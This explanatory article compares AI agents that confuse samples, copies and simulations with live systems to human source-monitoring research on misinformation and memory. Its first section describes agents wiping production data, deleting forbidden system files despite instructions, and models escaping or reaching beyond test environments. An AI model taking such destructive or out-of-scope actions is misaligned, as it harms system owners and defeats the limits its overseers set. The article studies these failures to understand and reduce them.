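# AI agents that confuse reference material with live systems, studied through source-monitoring research

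## What does it mean for an agent to mistake reference material for a live target?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating software, for example by running commands, opening web pages and querying databases. Much of what an agent reads is reference material, which is meant for reading or practice, such as documentation, sample data, copies and simulations. Other text leads to a live target, which is a real system, record or person that the agent's next action would affect. Agents sometimes act on one as though it were the other. The consequences can range from an error message to the loss of a company's customer data.

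Suppose a small online shop asks an agent to delete some test orders that are mixed in with genuine ones in its database. Staff entered the test orders last week while trying out a new checkout page. The agent opens three files. A setup guide explains how to connect to a database, using `db.example.com` as the sample server. A developer's note gives the address of a copy of the shop's database, `db2.shop.internal`, which the developer made yesterday for colleagues to practise on. A configuration file gives the address of the real database, `db1.shop.internal`.

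Before deleting anything, the agent needs to know which address leads to the shop's live database and whether yesterday's copy is a reliable guide to its current contents. It also needs to know that the request covers only the test orders. Each confusion looks different in the tool calls, which are the commands the model writes and the surrounding software carries out.

| What the agent runs | What it has confused | What follows |
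|---|---|---|
| Connects to `db.example.com` and tries to delete the test orders | The guide's sample name with a real server | The connection fails |
| Connects to `db2` and deletes the test orders | The copy with the real database | The command succeeds, the agent reports success, and the shop still has its test orders |
| Lists the test orders on `db2`, then deletes those order numbers on `db1` | Yesterday's contents with today's | The agent deletes an order that staff turned into a genuine sale this morning |
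| Connects to `db1` and runs `DELETE FROM orders`, with no condition, as a rehearsal | The real database with the copy | The shop loses every order |

Deleting from the copy is probably the hardest of these to notice, because the output is the same as a successful job's. The sample server name does little harm, but only because of an old convention. *Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (Eastlake and Panitz, 1999) listed `example.com` and endings such as `.test` and `.example` as reserved for documentation and testing, and warned that examples meant only for documentation can end up running on the live internet. If the guide had used a more natural-looking made-up name, a stranger might own it by now, and the agent might have offered that stranger the shop's password.

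### What the agent has to go on

Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defines agents as models using tools in a loop, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports. The model writes a tool call, the surrounding software executes it and returns the output as text, and the model reads that text and writes the next call. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that this happens with little to no human oversight, so an agent may send a delete command while nobody is watching. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes every tool call as a real side effect, possibly an irreversible one. The call's output then typically goes back to the model with no explicit mark of how far to trust it.

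A model's context is all the text it can read at a given moment. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes it as one continuous stream of tokens (the word fragments that models process), containing instructions, retrieved files and the model's own earlier output. Developers divide the stream with role tags, which show whether text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model. The tags also indicate how much authority the text has. A model should do what a user asks, but it should treat a web page fetched by a tool only as information. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers, has its own tag.

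Role tags do not solve the shop's problem, though. The agent opened all three files with a tool, so all three addresses carry the same tag. A model that read every tag perfectly would still have to work out which address is a sample, which is a copy and which is real. (Models do not read the tags perfectly either: Ye and colleagues find that they go largely by how a text sounds.)

A system's appearance may not show an agent whether it is live. Software teams usually run a production version of a system, which customers use, and a staging version for tests. The *Dev/prod parity* section of The Twelve-Factor App, a guide to building web software, advises teams to keep the two as similar as possible, because small differences let code pass its tests in staging and then fail in production. Some teams even copy production data into staging. GitLab, which hosts software projects, did this every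 24 hours, according to its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017). An agent that looks through the tables of such a database finds real customers' records in either version.

### Source, status and scope

The source of a piece of content is where it came from, such as the user, a web page, a tool, a summary or the model itself. Status is whether a thing is a copy, an example, a simulation or the live system. Scope is the set of systems and actions that the task permits. An agent can get any one of these right and another wrong, but they are easy to confuse because they tend to agree in ordinary work.

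Suppose an agent correctly traces an address to the shop's own configuration file, but the line labelled "staging" mistakenly contains the address of `db1`, the real database. The agent is right about the source of the address but wrong about the status of the database, and it deletes data freely because it trusts the label. Or suppose the agent correctly identifies `db1` as the real database but gets the source of an instruction wrong. It reads a line in the setup guide about emptying all tables before a fresh installation and follows it as if the user had asked for that.

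An agent can get the scope wrong even when it gets everything else right. Suppose it finds a second real database on the same machine, where the accounts department keeps some test invoices, and deletes those too, though nobody asked it to. The reverse also happens. An agent told to touch only the copy can keep to that limit in its reasoning and still send the command to `db1`. Anthropic has described both kinds of failure in its security tests, where the prompts set no scope. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was in scope, while Claude Mythos 5 kept calling the real internet a simulation.

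A copy can also be a live target. A backup, for example, is live for the purpose of deletion, because its owners are counting on it. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) had small language models work on the databases of an invented shop, with staging and production data side by side and a backup copy of the orders next to the originals. With the databases on their default settings, 392 trials ended in permanent loss of protected records, and in 215 of those the agent destroyed only the backup. These 215 losses can't all fairly be blamed on confusion in the agents, because in 154 of them the prompt told the agent to remove everything that was not on a list, and the list left the backup out.

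Actions on a copy can also affect systems outside it. When GitLab loaded production data into staging, it removed the webhooks, which are automatic messages to other services, so that nothing in the copy could trigger them by accident. An agent working on a copy should therefore consider whether the particular action would change anything that somebody relies on.

### Two directions of error

An agent can confuse reference material with a live target in two ways. "Reference taken for live" means treating a copy, an example or a simulation as the real or current thing. An office worker who phones the fire brigade during a drill makes this mistake. "Live taken for reference" means treating a live target as a copy, an example or a simulation. An office worker makes this mistake by hearing a real fire alarm, assuming it is a drill and continuing to type.

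People make both errors at work, with serious results. In January 2017, a GitLab engineer was trying to repair the company's secondary database, which mirrors the primary one. The engineer wiped the database directory on the primary machine, thinking it was the secondary, and stopped the command within a second or two of noticing the mistake, but about 300 GB had already been deleted. The two machines' names differed by a single digit. The company planned, among other fixes, to change the command prompt on all its machines to make it easier for engineers to see which one they were using.

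The opposite error caused Hawaii's false missile alert of January 13, 2018. MPR News (2018) reported a preliminary finding by the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, that an emergency worker had mistaken a drill for a real attack. The recorded message began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", as CBS News (2018) reported, but in between it used the wording for a real threat, "this is not a drill". The worker said that only "this is not a drill" had registered.

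When an agent can delete things, mistaking a live system for reference material usually does more harm than the reverse. Mistaking reference material for a live system tends to waste effort and leave a false report of success, but it can also do harm when the real thing would call for a drastic response, as in Hawaii. An agent also makes this second mistake when it treats stale information as current. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps writing queries from an old snapshot of a database's structure after someone has renamed the columns. Some of those queries fail, and others return wrong answers without warning.

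The closest experiment to the shop case is a task set by Kaya and colleagues. In the prompt, they told the agent that staging was full of junk from last sprint's tests and asked it to clean it up. One of the databases, Valkey, keeps its data in numbered compartments, and every connection starts in number 0. The researchers had put production in number 0 and staging in number 1, and they told the agent this in a system note. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials with permanent loss, the agent was working on staging but didn't switch to number 1 before running the command that empties the current compartment, so it emptied production.

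The count is a poor guide to what the strongest agents do, because the models had 8 to 12 billion parameters, ran on a laptop, and completed at most about a quarter of ordinary tasks on Valkey. It also doesn't establish the cause. An agent might have mistaken compartment 0 for staging, or it might have understood the layout but left out the switching command, and the resulting tool call would be the same. The experiment does show why the error is hard to block from outside. In scripted tests on three other databases, neither tight permissions nor a list of forbidden commands stopped a staging cleanup from running against production, because the cleanup was an ordinary statement that the agent's account was allowed to run.

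### Other failures that end the same way

If the agent connects to `db3.shop.internal`, an address that appears in none of the files, it has made the address up. This is hallucination, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as inaccurate or misleading information that a model generates and presents as factual. An agent that mistakes the copy for the real database has read a genuine address correctly but is wrong about what kind of thing it points to. The two errors need different remedies, because checking the address against the files would catch `db3` but not `db2`.

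Breaking an instruction is different from mistaking the target, and *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* has examples of both. In one, an instruction early in the task forbids changes to sensitive system files, and the agent later runs a script that deletes one, with the instruction still in its context. In another, a web page loads slowly, and the agent changes one user's profile while treating it as somebody else's. This second agent may be following its instructions faithfully but on the wrong profile, and it should stop if it learns whose page it is on. The agent that deleted the system file has no such mistake to correct if it knowingly disregarded the rule. "Knowingly" is a strong word for a language model, though, because an instruction can be in the context without affecting what the model writes.

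To escape from a test environment, an agent almost has to recognize that it is in one. In the shop example, an agent with access only to the copy would have to go looking for a password to the real database, which makes little sense unless it is distinguishing the two. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, 2026, that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's own models instead reached the internet through a connection that a misconfiguration had left open, and the company found no evidence that they had deliberately tried to escape, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

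Human memory research may help us understand these confusions, because people can also remember something but lose track of where it came from. Psychologists have studied how people judge the origins of their memories since the early 1980s, under the name of source monitoring. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted one of the field's experiments for six language models. The parallel may be loose, because an agent often still has the original text in its context when it goes wrong, while a person has only the memory.

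## How do people tell where a memory came from?

Someone who remembers that the office will close on Friday may not know whether a colleague said so, an email announced it, or they worked it out from the holiday calendar. The source-monitoring framework, which the psychologist Marcia Johnson developed with several colleagues, describes how people decide where a memory came from and why they sometimes get it wrong. Its central claim is that a memory normally has no label giving its origin, so people infer the origin from what the memory contains.

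Johnson and Carol Raye first applied this idea in 1981 to reality monitoring, which means distinguishing memories of what a person perceived from memories of what they thought or imagined. By 1993, Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay had extended it to every kind of source, according to Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*.

The framework covers three kinds of judgement. In external source monitoring, a person chooses between outside sources, for example whether Frank or Paul told them a joke. In internal source monitoring, a person distinguishes between their own actions and thoughts, for example whether they took a pill this morning or only thought about taking it. In reality monitoring, a person decides whether something came from outside or from their own head. In a 1981 experiment by Brewer and Treyens, people who had waited briefly in an office tended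 to remember books that weren't there, presumably because offices usually have them. All three judgements concern only source, not status or scope.

### Clues in the memory

*Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) groups the clues to a memory's source into four kinds. A memory may contain the time and place of an event, sensory detail such as colour or pitch, and meaning and emotion. It may also contain traces of the person's own mental work, such as the effort of reasoning something out. If someone remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, they may conclude that they heard it on the radio.

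On average, memories of imagined events have less sensory detail than memories of real ones and more traces of mental work, but some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, as Johnson and Mitchell point out. People also make more mistakes about where a memory came from when two sources are alike. If they hear a speaker say some words and imagine others, they are more likely to claim later that they heard an imagined word if they imagined it in the speaker's voice. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people more often claimed to have seen an object they had only imagined if it looked like one they had seen, as a lollipop looks like a magnifying glass. The more lookalikes they had seen, the more often they made the mistake.

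Garrison and colleagues tested 45 adults on familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Participants either read or heard the whole pair, or got only "Laurel and" and had to supply "Hardy" themselves. They then said the pair aloud or in their heads. In the test, they got the first word again and had to say whether they had perceived its partner, had imagined it, or whether the pair had not come up earlier in the experiment.

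Participants were worse at judging the source when they had listened than when they had read. The researchers had predicted this, because a word people say in their heads is more like a word they hear than one they see. Saying the pair aloud improved accuracy. Participants were also more likely to mistake a word they had supplied for one they had perceived than the reverse.

Many other experiments have found this bias towards outside sources. People also tend to credit an outside source with items that are new to them, which psychologists call the "it had to be you" effect. This is probably because people expect to remember the effort of thinking of something. When a memory has no trace of that effort, they conclude that it came from somebody else.

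### Quick and careful judgements

Most of these judgements are quick and take no deliberate thought. Johnson and Mitchell call them heuristic, meaning that a person roughly compares the memory with what such memories are usually like. For example, someone with a vivid picture of Frank talking to Paul at a party takes it as real because it feels like something they saw. Systematic judgements are slower and draw on other knowledge. If the person then remembers that Frank was out of town that week, the picture must be wrong, however vivid it is. Evidence outside the memory, such as an old train ticket, can also help.

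A person's criterion is how much evidence they need before deciding where a memory came from, and it depends on what they are trying to do. People are more likely to make the slower kind of judgement when a mistake would have serious consequences. They also get sources wrong more often when they are distracted. *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (Elliman, 2009) describes four experiments from 1997 in which Marsh, Landau and Hicks asked people to come up with new solutions to a problem after hearing other people's. Participants presented more old ideas as new when they were short of time. They did so less when the researchers told them to check sources carefully, or when they were alone with the experimenter and so less anonymous.

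Stronger incentives don't always help much. Elliman also describes a 2005 study in which Stark and colleagues offered people money for avoiding other people's ideas. Plagiarism fell only slightly, and nobody earned the reward. When asked to recall their own ideas, 75% of the participants included at least one that wasn't theirs, and when asked for new ideas, 92% gave at least one old idea. A stricter criterion presumably helps little if people no longer remember the detail that would identify the source.

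### Three errors

**Misinformation.** People sometimes remember a detail as part of an event when they only learned of it afterwards. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed students slides of a car that reached a junction and then hit a pedestrian. Some students saw a stop sign at the junction and others saw a yield sign. The students then answered a questionnaire that mentioned one of the two signs in passing. When they later had to pick the slide they had seen from a pair, 75% chose correctly if the questionnaire had named the right sign. Only 41% did if it had named the wrong one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

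Johnson and Mitchell count this as confusion between sources, which fits students who remembered the sign from the questionnaire and believed they had seen it. But a student who never noticed the sign in the slides could have chosen the same slide because they had no other information to go on than the questionnaire.

**Unconscious plagiarism.** Brown and Murphy (1989) had groups of four students take turns naming examples of a category. Each student then tried to recall only their own examples, and later to think of ones nobody had given. In the recall task, 75% of the students included at least one example that wasn't theirs, and in the second task, 70% offered at least one old example as new, according to Kellogg's summary, quoted in The Marginalian (2014). The share of answers that were plagiarized was much smaller, and Elliman puts it at 9% for the second task. The rate also depends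 heavily on the task. Marsh and Bower (1993), in *Eliciting cryptomnesia*, found substantially more plagiarism when people took turns with a computer at finding words in a puzzle.

In Brown and Murphy's experiment, a student who had given four examples had to recall four, and so might have filled the last place with one they knew was somebody else's. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, avoided this problem by letting people stop when they liked. They also asked people to recall their partner's ideas, which earlier researchers had not done. Participants made mistakes in both tasks, but they credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's as their own, so vanity is a poor explanation of unconscious plagiarism.

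**False fame.** People can mistake a name for a famous one merely because they read it recently. *Attention, memory and consciousness* (Balota, 2026) describes an experiment by Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley in which people read aloud 40 made-up-sounding names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Some only read the names, while others also listened for a particular digit in a stream of numbers. The researchers told everyone that none of the names belonged to a famous person. Then they mixed these names with famous ones and new non-famous ones, and asked which were famous. People who had read with full attention called the old names famous less often than the new non-famous ones, while those who had listened for digits called the old names famous more often. The old names felt familiar to the digit listeners, but they couldn't trace the feeling to the list.

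Time can have the same effect as distraction. Bjork and Bjork (2003) report the figures from a related experiment:

| Test | Old non-famous names called famous | New non-famous names called famous |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 12% | 21% |
| After 24 hours | 16% | 8% |

The usual explanation is that a name still feels familiar after people forget reading it on the list. The figures only partly support this. On the later test, people wrongly called old names famous 4 percentage points more often than on the earlier one, and new names 13 points less often, so most of the reversal comes from names that nobody had read. People may have used a stricter standard for fame on the later test. Still, a day after reading the list, they were twice as likely to call an old name famous as a new one.

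### Guessing from what is likely

When people remember a statement but not who made it, they often attribute it to whoever seems likely to have made it. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who half remembers a political claim. They may decide that they read it in a left-wing newspaper because it sounds like something such a paper would print, even if they don't remember reading the paper. This method works well unless the claim came from a newspaper that people wouldn't expect to print it.

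People also use proportions they have picked up from the situation. In a group of four, three quarters of the ideas come from somebody else, so "somebody else" is the best guess for an idea of unknown origin. Hollins and colleagues note that in plagiarism experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks, people who had contributed a larger share of the ideas at the start credited fewer of their own ideas to others and claimed more of other people's as their own.

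Bayen and colleagues (2000) concluded that expectations seem to affect how people guess a source and not how well they remember it, according to *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?*. But later work found that people can be better at remembering a source that surprised them, for example when a person with a trustworthy face turned out to be a cheat. *Memory and metamemory for social interactions* reports such an advantage, and also that it shrank when people had to predict, while learning, how well they would remember. So expectations can bias guesses towards the likely source while making an unlikely source easier to remember.

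### Separating memory from guessing

A simple count of correct answers doesn't reveal either effect, because a lucky guess looks the same as a memory. Batchelder and Riefer (1990) addressed this with a multinomial model, which splits each answer into a series of steps and gives each step a probability. Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder revised the model in 1996.

Suppose a listener hears a number of statements about health, half from a doctor (source A) and half from a lawyer (source B). Later the listener sees these statements mixed with new ones and answers "A", "B" or "new" to each. The model has five probabilities:

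- *D* is the probability that the listener recognises an old statement as old.
- *d* is the probability that the listener remembers the source of a statement, given that they recognise it.
- *a* is the probability of guessing "A" for a statement that the listener recognises but whose source they don't remember.
- *b* is the probability of guessing that a statement is old when the listener doesn't recognise it.
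- *g* is the probability of guessing "A" for a statement that the listener has only guessed to be old.

For a statement that really came from the doctor, the probability of the answer "A" is

P("A") = *Dd* + *D*(1 − *d*)*a* + (1 − *D*)*bg*

Each term is one way to reach the answer. The listener may recognise the statement and remember the doctor saying it (*Dd*). They may recognise it, forget who said it and guess the doctor. Or they may not recognise it, guess that it is old and then guess the doctor.

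Let *D* = 0.8, *d* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3. Let *a* and *g* both be 0.7, because the statements are about health and the listener therefore guesses "doctor" 70% of the time. The three terms are then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28, and 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.042, so the probability of correctly answering "A" when the statement came from the doctor is 0.722. If the statement came from the lawyer, remembering the source leads to "B", so the first term drops out and the probability of wrongly answering "A" is 0.28 + 0.042 = 0.322.

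The other answers follow in the same way. In the 1996 revision, people can sometimes know for certain that a statement is new, whereas in the earlier version they could only guess. The table makes the common simplifying assumption that the probability of knowing this also equals *D*.

| Statement | Answer "A" | Answer "B" | Answer "new" |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the doctor (A) | 0.722 | 0.138 | 0.140 |
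| From the lawyer (B) | 0.322 | 0.538 | 0.140 |
| New | 0.042 | 0.018 | 0.940 |

A common score for such a test is the proportion of statements the listener called old that they also assigned to the right person. This is 0.722 out of 0.860, or 84%, for the doctor and 0.538 out of 0.860, or 63%, for the lawyer. The whole difference comes from guessing, because *d* is 0.5 for both, but the scores make it look as if the listener remembers the doctor much better.

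Researchers work backwards from such a table to the probabilities. The listener calls 86% of old statements old but 6% of new ones, and the difference gives *D* = 0.8. They answer "A" to 72.2% of the doctor's statements and 32.2% of the lawyer's. Guesses add the same amount to both figures, so subtracting one from the other leaves *Dd* = 0.4, and dividing by *D* gives *d* = 0.5. The model thus separates discrimination (*d*), which is how well a judge tells two sources apart, from guessing bias (*a* and *g*), which is the answer the judge favours when it can't tell.

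*Does sleep benefit source memory?* argues that studies of sleep have probably disagreed partly because they used different measures, all of which mix memory with guessing to some degree. Some studies simply counted correct answers.

### Where psychologists disagree

The source-monitoring framework has done well at explaining errors. Gingerich and Sullivan (2013), in *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, reviewed two decades of research on unconscious plagiarism and judged it the most plausible account. However, the framework is easier to fit to a result than to test. Garrison and colleagues explained in advance how they would interpret either outcome of speaking the words aloud. If speaking made people worse at judging the source, that would be because it added the same sounds and movements to both kinds of memory, and if it made them better, that would be because it added something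 different to each. The framework therefore didn't predict which outcome would occur, though it did predict that listening would be harder than reading.

Marsh and Bower proposed a simpler explanation of plagiarism, in which people judge where an idea came from only by how strong their memory of it is. If the memory is weak, they think the idea is new. If it is strong, they think the idea is their own, and if it is in between, they think it is somebody else's. Marsh and Landau (1995) found support for this by varying the order in which people and a computer produced solutions. Participants claimed more of the computer's solutions when these came 20 minutes after their own and so were fresher in memory. But strength alone can't easily explain a result from Stark and Perfect (2007), reported by Elliman. People later claimed 8.8% of other people's ideas if they had spent time improving them,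 compared with 3.3% if they had only imagined them and 3.1% if they had only encountered them again. Improving an idea leaves traces of one's own thinking, and according to the source-monitoring framework, people take those traces as a sign that the idea is theirs.

Hollins and colleagues point out that a memory has to come to mind before people can judge its source. People asked what they wore to their last party may think of several outfits and have to check each one, but if it was a fancy-dress party, probably only one comes to mind. In one of their experiments, participants reported everything that occurred to them and marked which items answered the question. They credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's ideas as their own, partly because their own ideas came to mind more readily and partly because they checked less well. Errors increased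 after a delay entirely because checking got worse.

In the multinomial model, people can remember an item's source only if they recognise the item. *Relationship Between Item and Source Memory* argues that the evidence for this may result from the order of the questions, since researchers usually test recognition before asking about the source.

A longer-running dispute is whether source memory is all or nothing. In the model, the listener either remembers who spoke or guesses. Hicks, Marsh and Ritschel, in *The role of recollection and partial information in source monitoring*, asked people after each source judgement whether they could recollect details of the event or merely knew that the item was old. A high proportion of the correct source judgements came with "know" answers, so vague memories seem to contain some usable information about their source. Threshold models can explain part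 of this by adding a step between remembering and guessing. *Emotional valence boosts partial and specific source memory* uses a version in which a person can remember the type of source but not the particular one.

In continuous accounts, evidence about the source comes in degrees, and people name a source when they have enough evidence for it. Osth and colleagues (2018), in *The list strength effect in source memory*, used a model of this kind. The model compares a reminder with everything in memory at once, and each stored item adds random variation, so the evidence for a source is noisy. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, used response times to study source decisions as a build-up of evidence over time.

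The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when people become more or less willing to answer "A". In the multinomial model, the gap between the rates of correct and mistaken "A" answers stays the same. If *a* and *g* fall from 0.7 to 0.3 in the example, the rates become 0.538 and 0.138, which are still 0.4 apart, so plotting one rate against the other gives a straight line. If evidence comes in degrees, the gap should be widest at intermediate levels of willingness and shrink towards both extremes, which gives a curve.

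Yonelinas (1999) found nearly straight lines for source judgements. Slotnick and Dodson (2005) found curves when they looked only at items people had recognised with high confidence, and argued that poorly recognised items had been flattening the line. If they are right, some of what the multinomial model counts as guessing is weak memory, and a change in how much evidence people demand could be mistaken for a change in how well they tell the sources apart.

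## What reduces source errors in people?

A person may get the source of a memory wrong because the details that would identify it have faded, or because they answered without looking for those details. Careless answering is easier to fix, and a better question or a warning just before the answer often helps. If the details have faded, most remedies have to come earlier, while people are taking in the information.

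### Asking where a memory came from

Lindsay and Johnson (1989) showed people a picture and then gave them a text about it. For some people, the text mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. Everyone then took a surprise memory test. The yes/no version asked whether each object had been in the picture. The four-option version asked whether it had been in the picture, the text, both or neither. On the yes/no version, misled people claimed to have seen the suggested objects more often than people who had read an accurate text. On the four-option version they did not, according to *And That's the Way It Was?*, a master's thesis that repeated the experiment (Nuest, 1993).

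The usual explanation is that the question's format changes people's criterion. An object from the text feels familiar, and a yes/no question lets people answer "yes" on that feeling alone. The four options make them consider why it feels familiar.

There were two other possible explanations. People taking the yes/no test might have known that an object came from the text and said "yes" anyway, because they trusted the text. And people taking the source test might have taken an option such as "only in the text" as a warning that the text contained extra objects. Lindsay and Johnson ran a second experiment, in which the yes/no test asked what people "remember seeing" and the source test no longer gave that warning, and found the same result.

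They had tested people immediately, while the details were fresh. Nuest added a week's delay, and the source question still prevented the error. People with vivid mental imagery remembered the picture better than others but were also more easily misled, perhaps because they had pictured the objects in the text as they read.

Asking about sources also helps older people. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* describes a similar experiment with 128 older adults, who also wrote down what was in the picture before and after reading the text. Misled participants made the error on a yes/no test but not on a source test. According to *False memories and aging* (2022), Dywan and Jacoby found that older adults are more likely than younger ones to mistake a recently read name for a famous one. Multhaup (1995) found that older adults could largely avoid this mistake when the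 test asked where they knew each name from.

Asking people about the source doesn't always work, however. Zaragoza and Lane (1994) asked people questions about a series of slides, and some of the questions mentioned items that had not been in the slides. They later warned people about this and asked for the source of each item. Many people still said they had seen items that only the questions had mentioned. To answer a question that mentioned such an item, a person probably had to picture it in the scene. The memory then contains the kind of visual detail that normally comes from seeing something, so even a careful check can lead to the wrong answer.

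### Warnings

People can be warned before or after they see misleading information. Early warnings probably work because people can spot the false details as they read them, as Higham (2017) points out. A late warning has to work on what people already remember.

Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined the results of 25 papers on late warnings. In these studies, people witnessed an event, received false details about it, and got a warning immediately before the memory test. Some of the studies also tested people without a warning, which gives a direct comparison:

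| | No warning | Late warning |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered the original detail, with no false detail suggested | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| Remembered the original detail after a false suggestion | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| Reported the false detail, though nobody had suggested it | 17.7% | 19.5% |
| Reported the false detail after a false suggestion | 42.3% | 28.5% |

Misinformation lowered accuracy by 23.2 percentage points when people got no warning and by 8.1 points when they got one, a little over a third as much.

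The paper also gives a figure of 43% for how much of the effect is left after a warning, which comes from odds ratios. If 80% of people answer correctly without misinformation, the odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1. If 60% answer correctly after misinformation, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the odds ratio is 4 ÷ 1.5 = 2.67. For memory of the original details, the average odds ratio was 3.40 without a warning and 1.47 with one, which is 43% as large. But an odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so dividing one ratio by the other is a strange way to measure how much of the effect is left. The percentage points are easier to interpret.

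After a warning, accuracy fell by only 3.3 points for details that nobody had tried to distort, and that drop may be chance. This suggests that warnings don't simply make people suspicious of everything they remember. But the averages don't show whether warned people got better at telling the sources apart or merely stopped giving the suggested answer.

Discrediting the source in the warning, for example by saying that the account was the driver's own version in court, made no difference on average. Warnings that named the false detail did not differ significantly from those that said only that there might be errors, though only two papers had tested naming it. In three studies, the researchers explained why the false details were there, as in a debriefing after an experiment. No significant misinformation effect remained in these studies, but under a stricter analysis the advantage of these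 warnings over others was only marginally significant.

Experiments that compare warnings directly are probably a better guide to how to word a warning than comparisons across studies. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, report a 2017 experiment in which warnings about particular items worked much better than general ones. But someone who knows which detail is false can usually just correct it, so Blank and Launay want more research on warnings for cases where nobody knows what the errors are, or whether there are any.

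Researchers used to think that late warnings were much weaker than early ones. In a 1982 study by Greene, Flynn and Loftus, learning that an inexperienced police cadet had written the misleading report helped people only if they learned it before reading. Later results are more mixed. Karanian and colleagues (2020) found that early and late warnings improved accuracy by similar amounts, and Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020) adds that early warnings still reduced errors when witnesses had to recall the event repeatedly. But Loftus and colleagues report that early warnings become less effective over long delays.

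Repetition may also make warnings less effective. In a 2003 study by Eakin, Schreiber and Sergent-Marshall, a late warning worked if people had met the false detail once but not if they had met it more often, though Bulevich and colleagues (2022) found that warnings could help even with repeated details. Hearing the same false detail from several people doesn't seem to add to the risk of error. O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase*, varied the number of repetitions and the number of witnesses separately, and only repetition made people more suggestible.

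Recent work generally supports warning people about misinformation. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* covers 432 studies with 51,845 participants and finds that late warnings reduce the misinformation effect. Results varied so much between studies that the paper suggests treating it as a family of related effects. *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (2024) reports that alerting people to misinformation made them more accurate and reduced their overconfidence when they felt surest.

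In *Protecting against misinformation*, two people sat side by side in front of one screen but saw different versions of a crime. They then misled each other when they discussed it. An extended warning before the individual memory test eliminated the effect of the discussion, while two other techniques only reduced it.

### Errors in stories

Warnings helped readers of fiction much less. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories that contained claims about the world, some of them false. For example, a character might say that sailors use a compass to navigate by the stars, when the correct instrument is a sextant. On a later general-knowledge test, people who had read the errors gave those wrong answers more often than people who hadn't, even for fairly well-known facts.

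Many readers correctly remembered that an answer had been in the story but believed they had also known it before the experiment, and they still used fiction as fact. Asking them where they had read it would not have been enough, because they also needed to ask whether it was true.

Marsh and Fazio (2006) tried three ways to keep readers from picking up errors in stories. Warning readers that the stories contained errors made no difference. Simplifying the stories, to leave readers more attention for checking, didn't help either. When readers were asked to press a key whenever they noticed an error, they picked up fewer errors, but still some.

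Late warnings work for eyewitnesses, but a warning about stories does little, and the reason isn't obvious. An eyewitness has seen the right answer recently, and the warning gives them a reason to search their memory for that one event. Someone reading a story has no such event to recall and would have to check each sentence against everything they know. They also have some reason to trust a story's background details, which are mostly true. The key-press result suggests that people can check as they read but rarely do without a reminder at each step.

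### Making sources easier to tell apart

People find it easier to reject a false memory if a real one would include an unusual detail. Dodson and Schacter (2001) used lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired". People who learn such a list often claim that it included "sleep" when it didn't. Those who had said the words aloud while learning them made this mistake less often than those who had only heard them. Dodson and Schacter call the reasoning behind this the distinctiveness heuristic. People who said every word aloud expect to remember doing so, and if they don't remember saying "sleep", they conclude that it wasn't on the list.

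The "it had to be you" effect rests on the same kind of inference, in which people treat a missing trace as evidence. The inference is only reliable if they are right to expect a trace. Schacter, Israel and Racine (1999) found that people made fewer false claims after studying every list with pictures. When each person studied some lists with pictures and others without, they made false claims about equally often for both. Failing to remember a picture was no longer evidence that a word was new, because some of the studied words had never had one.

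If sources are too alike, even a very strong warning can fail. Lindsay (1990) told people that the story they had read contained no correct answer to any question on the test, so they could reject anything they remembered from the story if they could tell it came from there. Higham lists this among the experiments in which misinformation still had a clear effect, but only for the condition where the two sources were similar.

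Cues at the test can partly restore people's ability to tell sources apart. Bekerian and Bowers (1983) repeated the experiment with the stop and yield signs but showed the test slides in the original order, and the misinformation effect disappeared. However, they left out the week's delay used in one of the original experiments, so fresher memories may explain the result. In *Avoiding Misinformation*, Abeles and Morton (1999) had 48 people read a description of a photograph before seeing it. Misleading details in the description affected a test that used words but not one that used pictures. This result is useful for testing eyewitnesses, but only if the examiner has suitable pictures.

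Testing people's memory of an event soon after it happens has mixed effects, as *Retrieval Can Increase or Decrease Suggestibility Depending on How Memory is Tested* explains. It can improve their later memory for sources, but it can also make them more suggestible. Early testing tends to help with details that came from only one source and to increase confusion about details that came from several. The analysis of 432 studies found no significant effect of early testing overall.

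### Attention and delay

People make fewer source errors when they can concentrate, both while learning something and while judging it later. Distraction during learning increased these errors in the false-fame experiment. *Dual Task Demands and Gist Based False Recognition of Pictures* (2022) links doing a second task during the test to more such errors.

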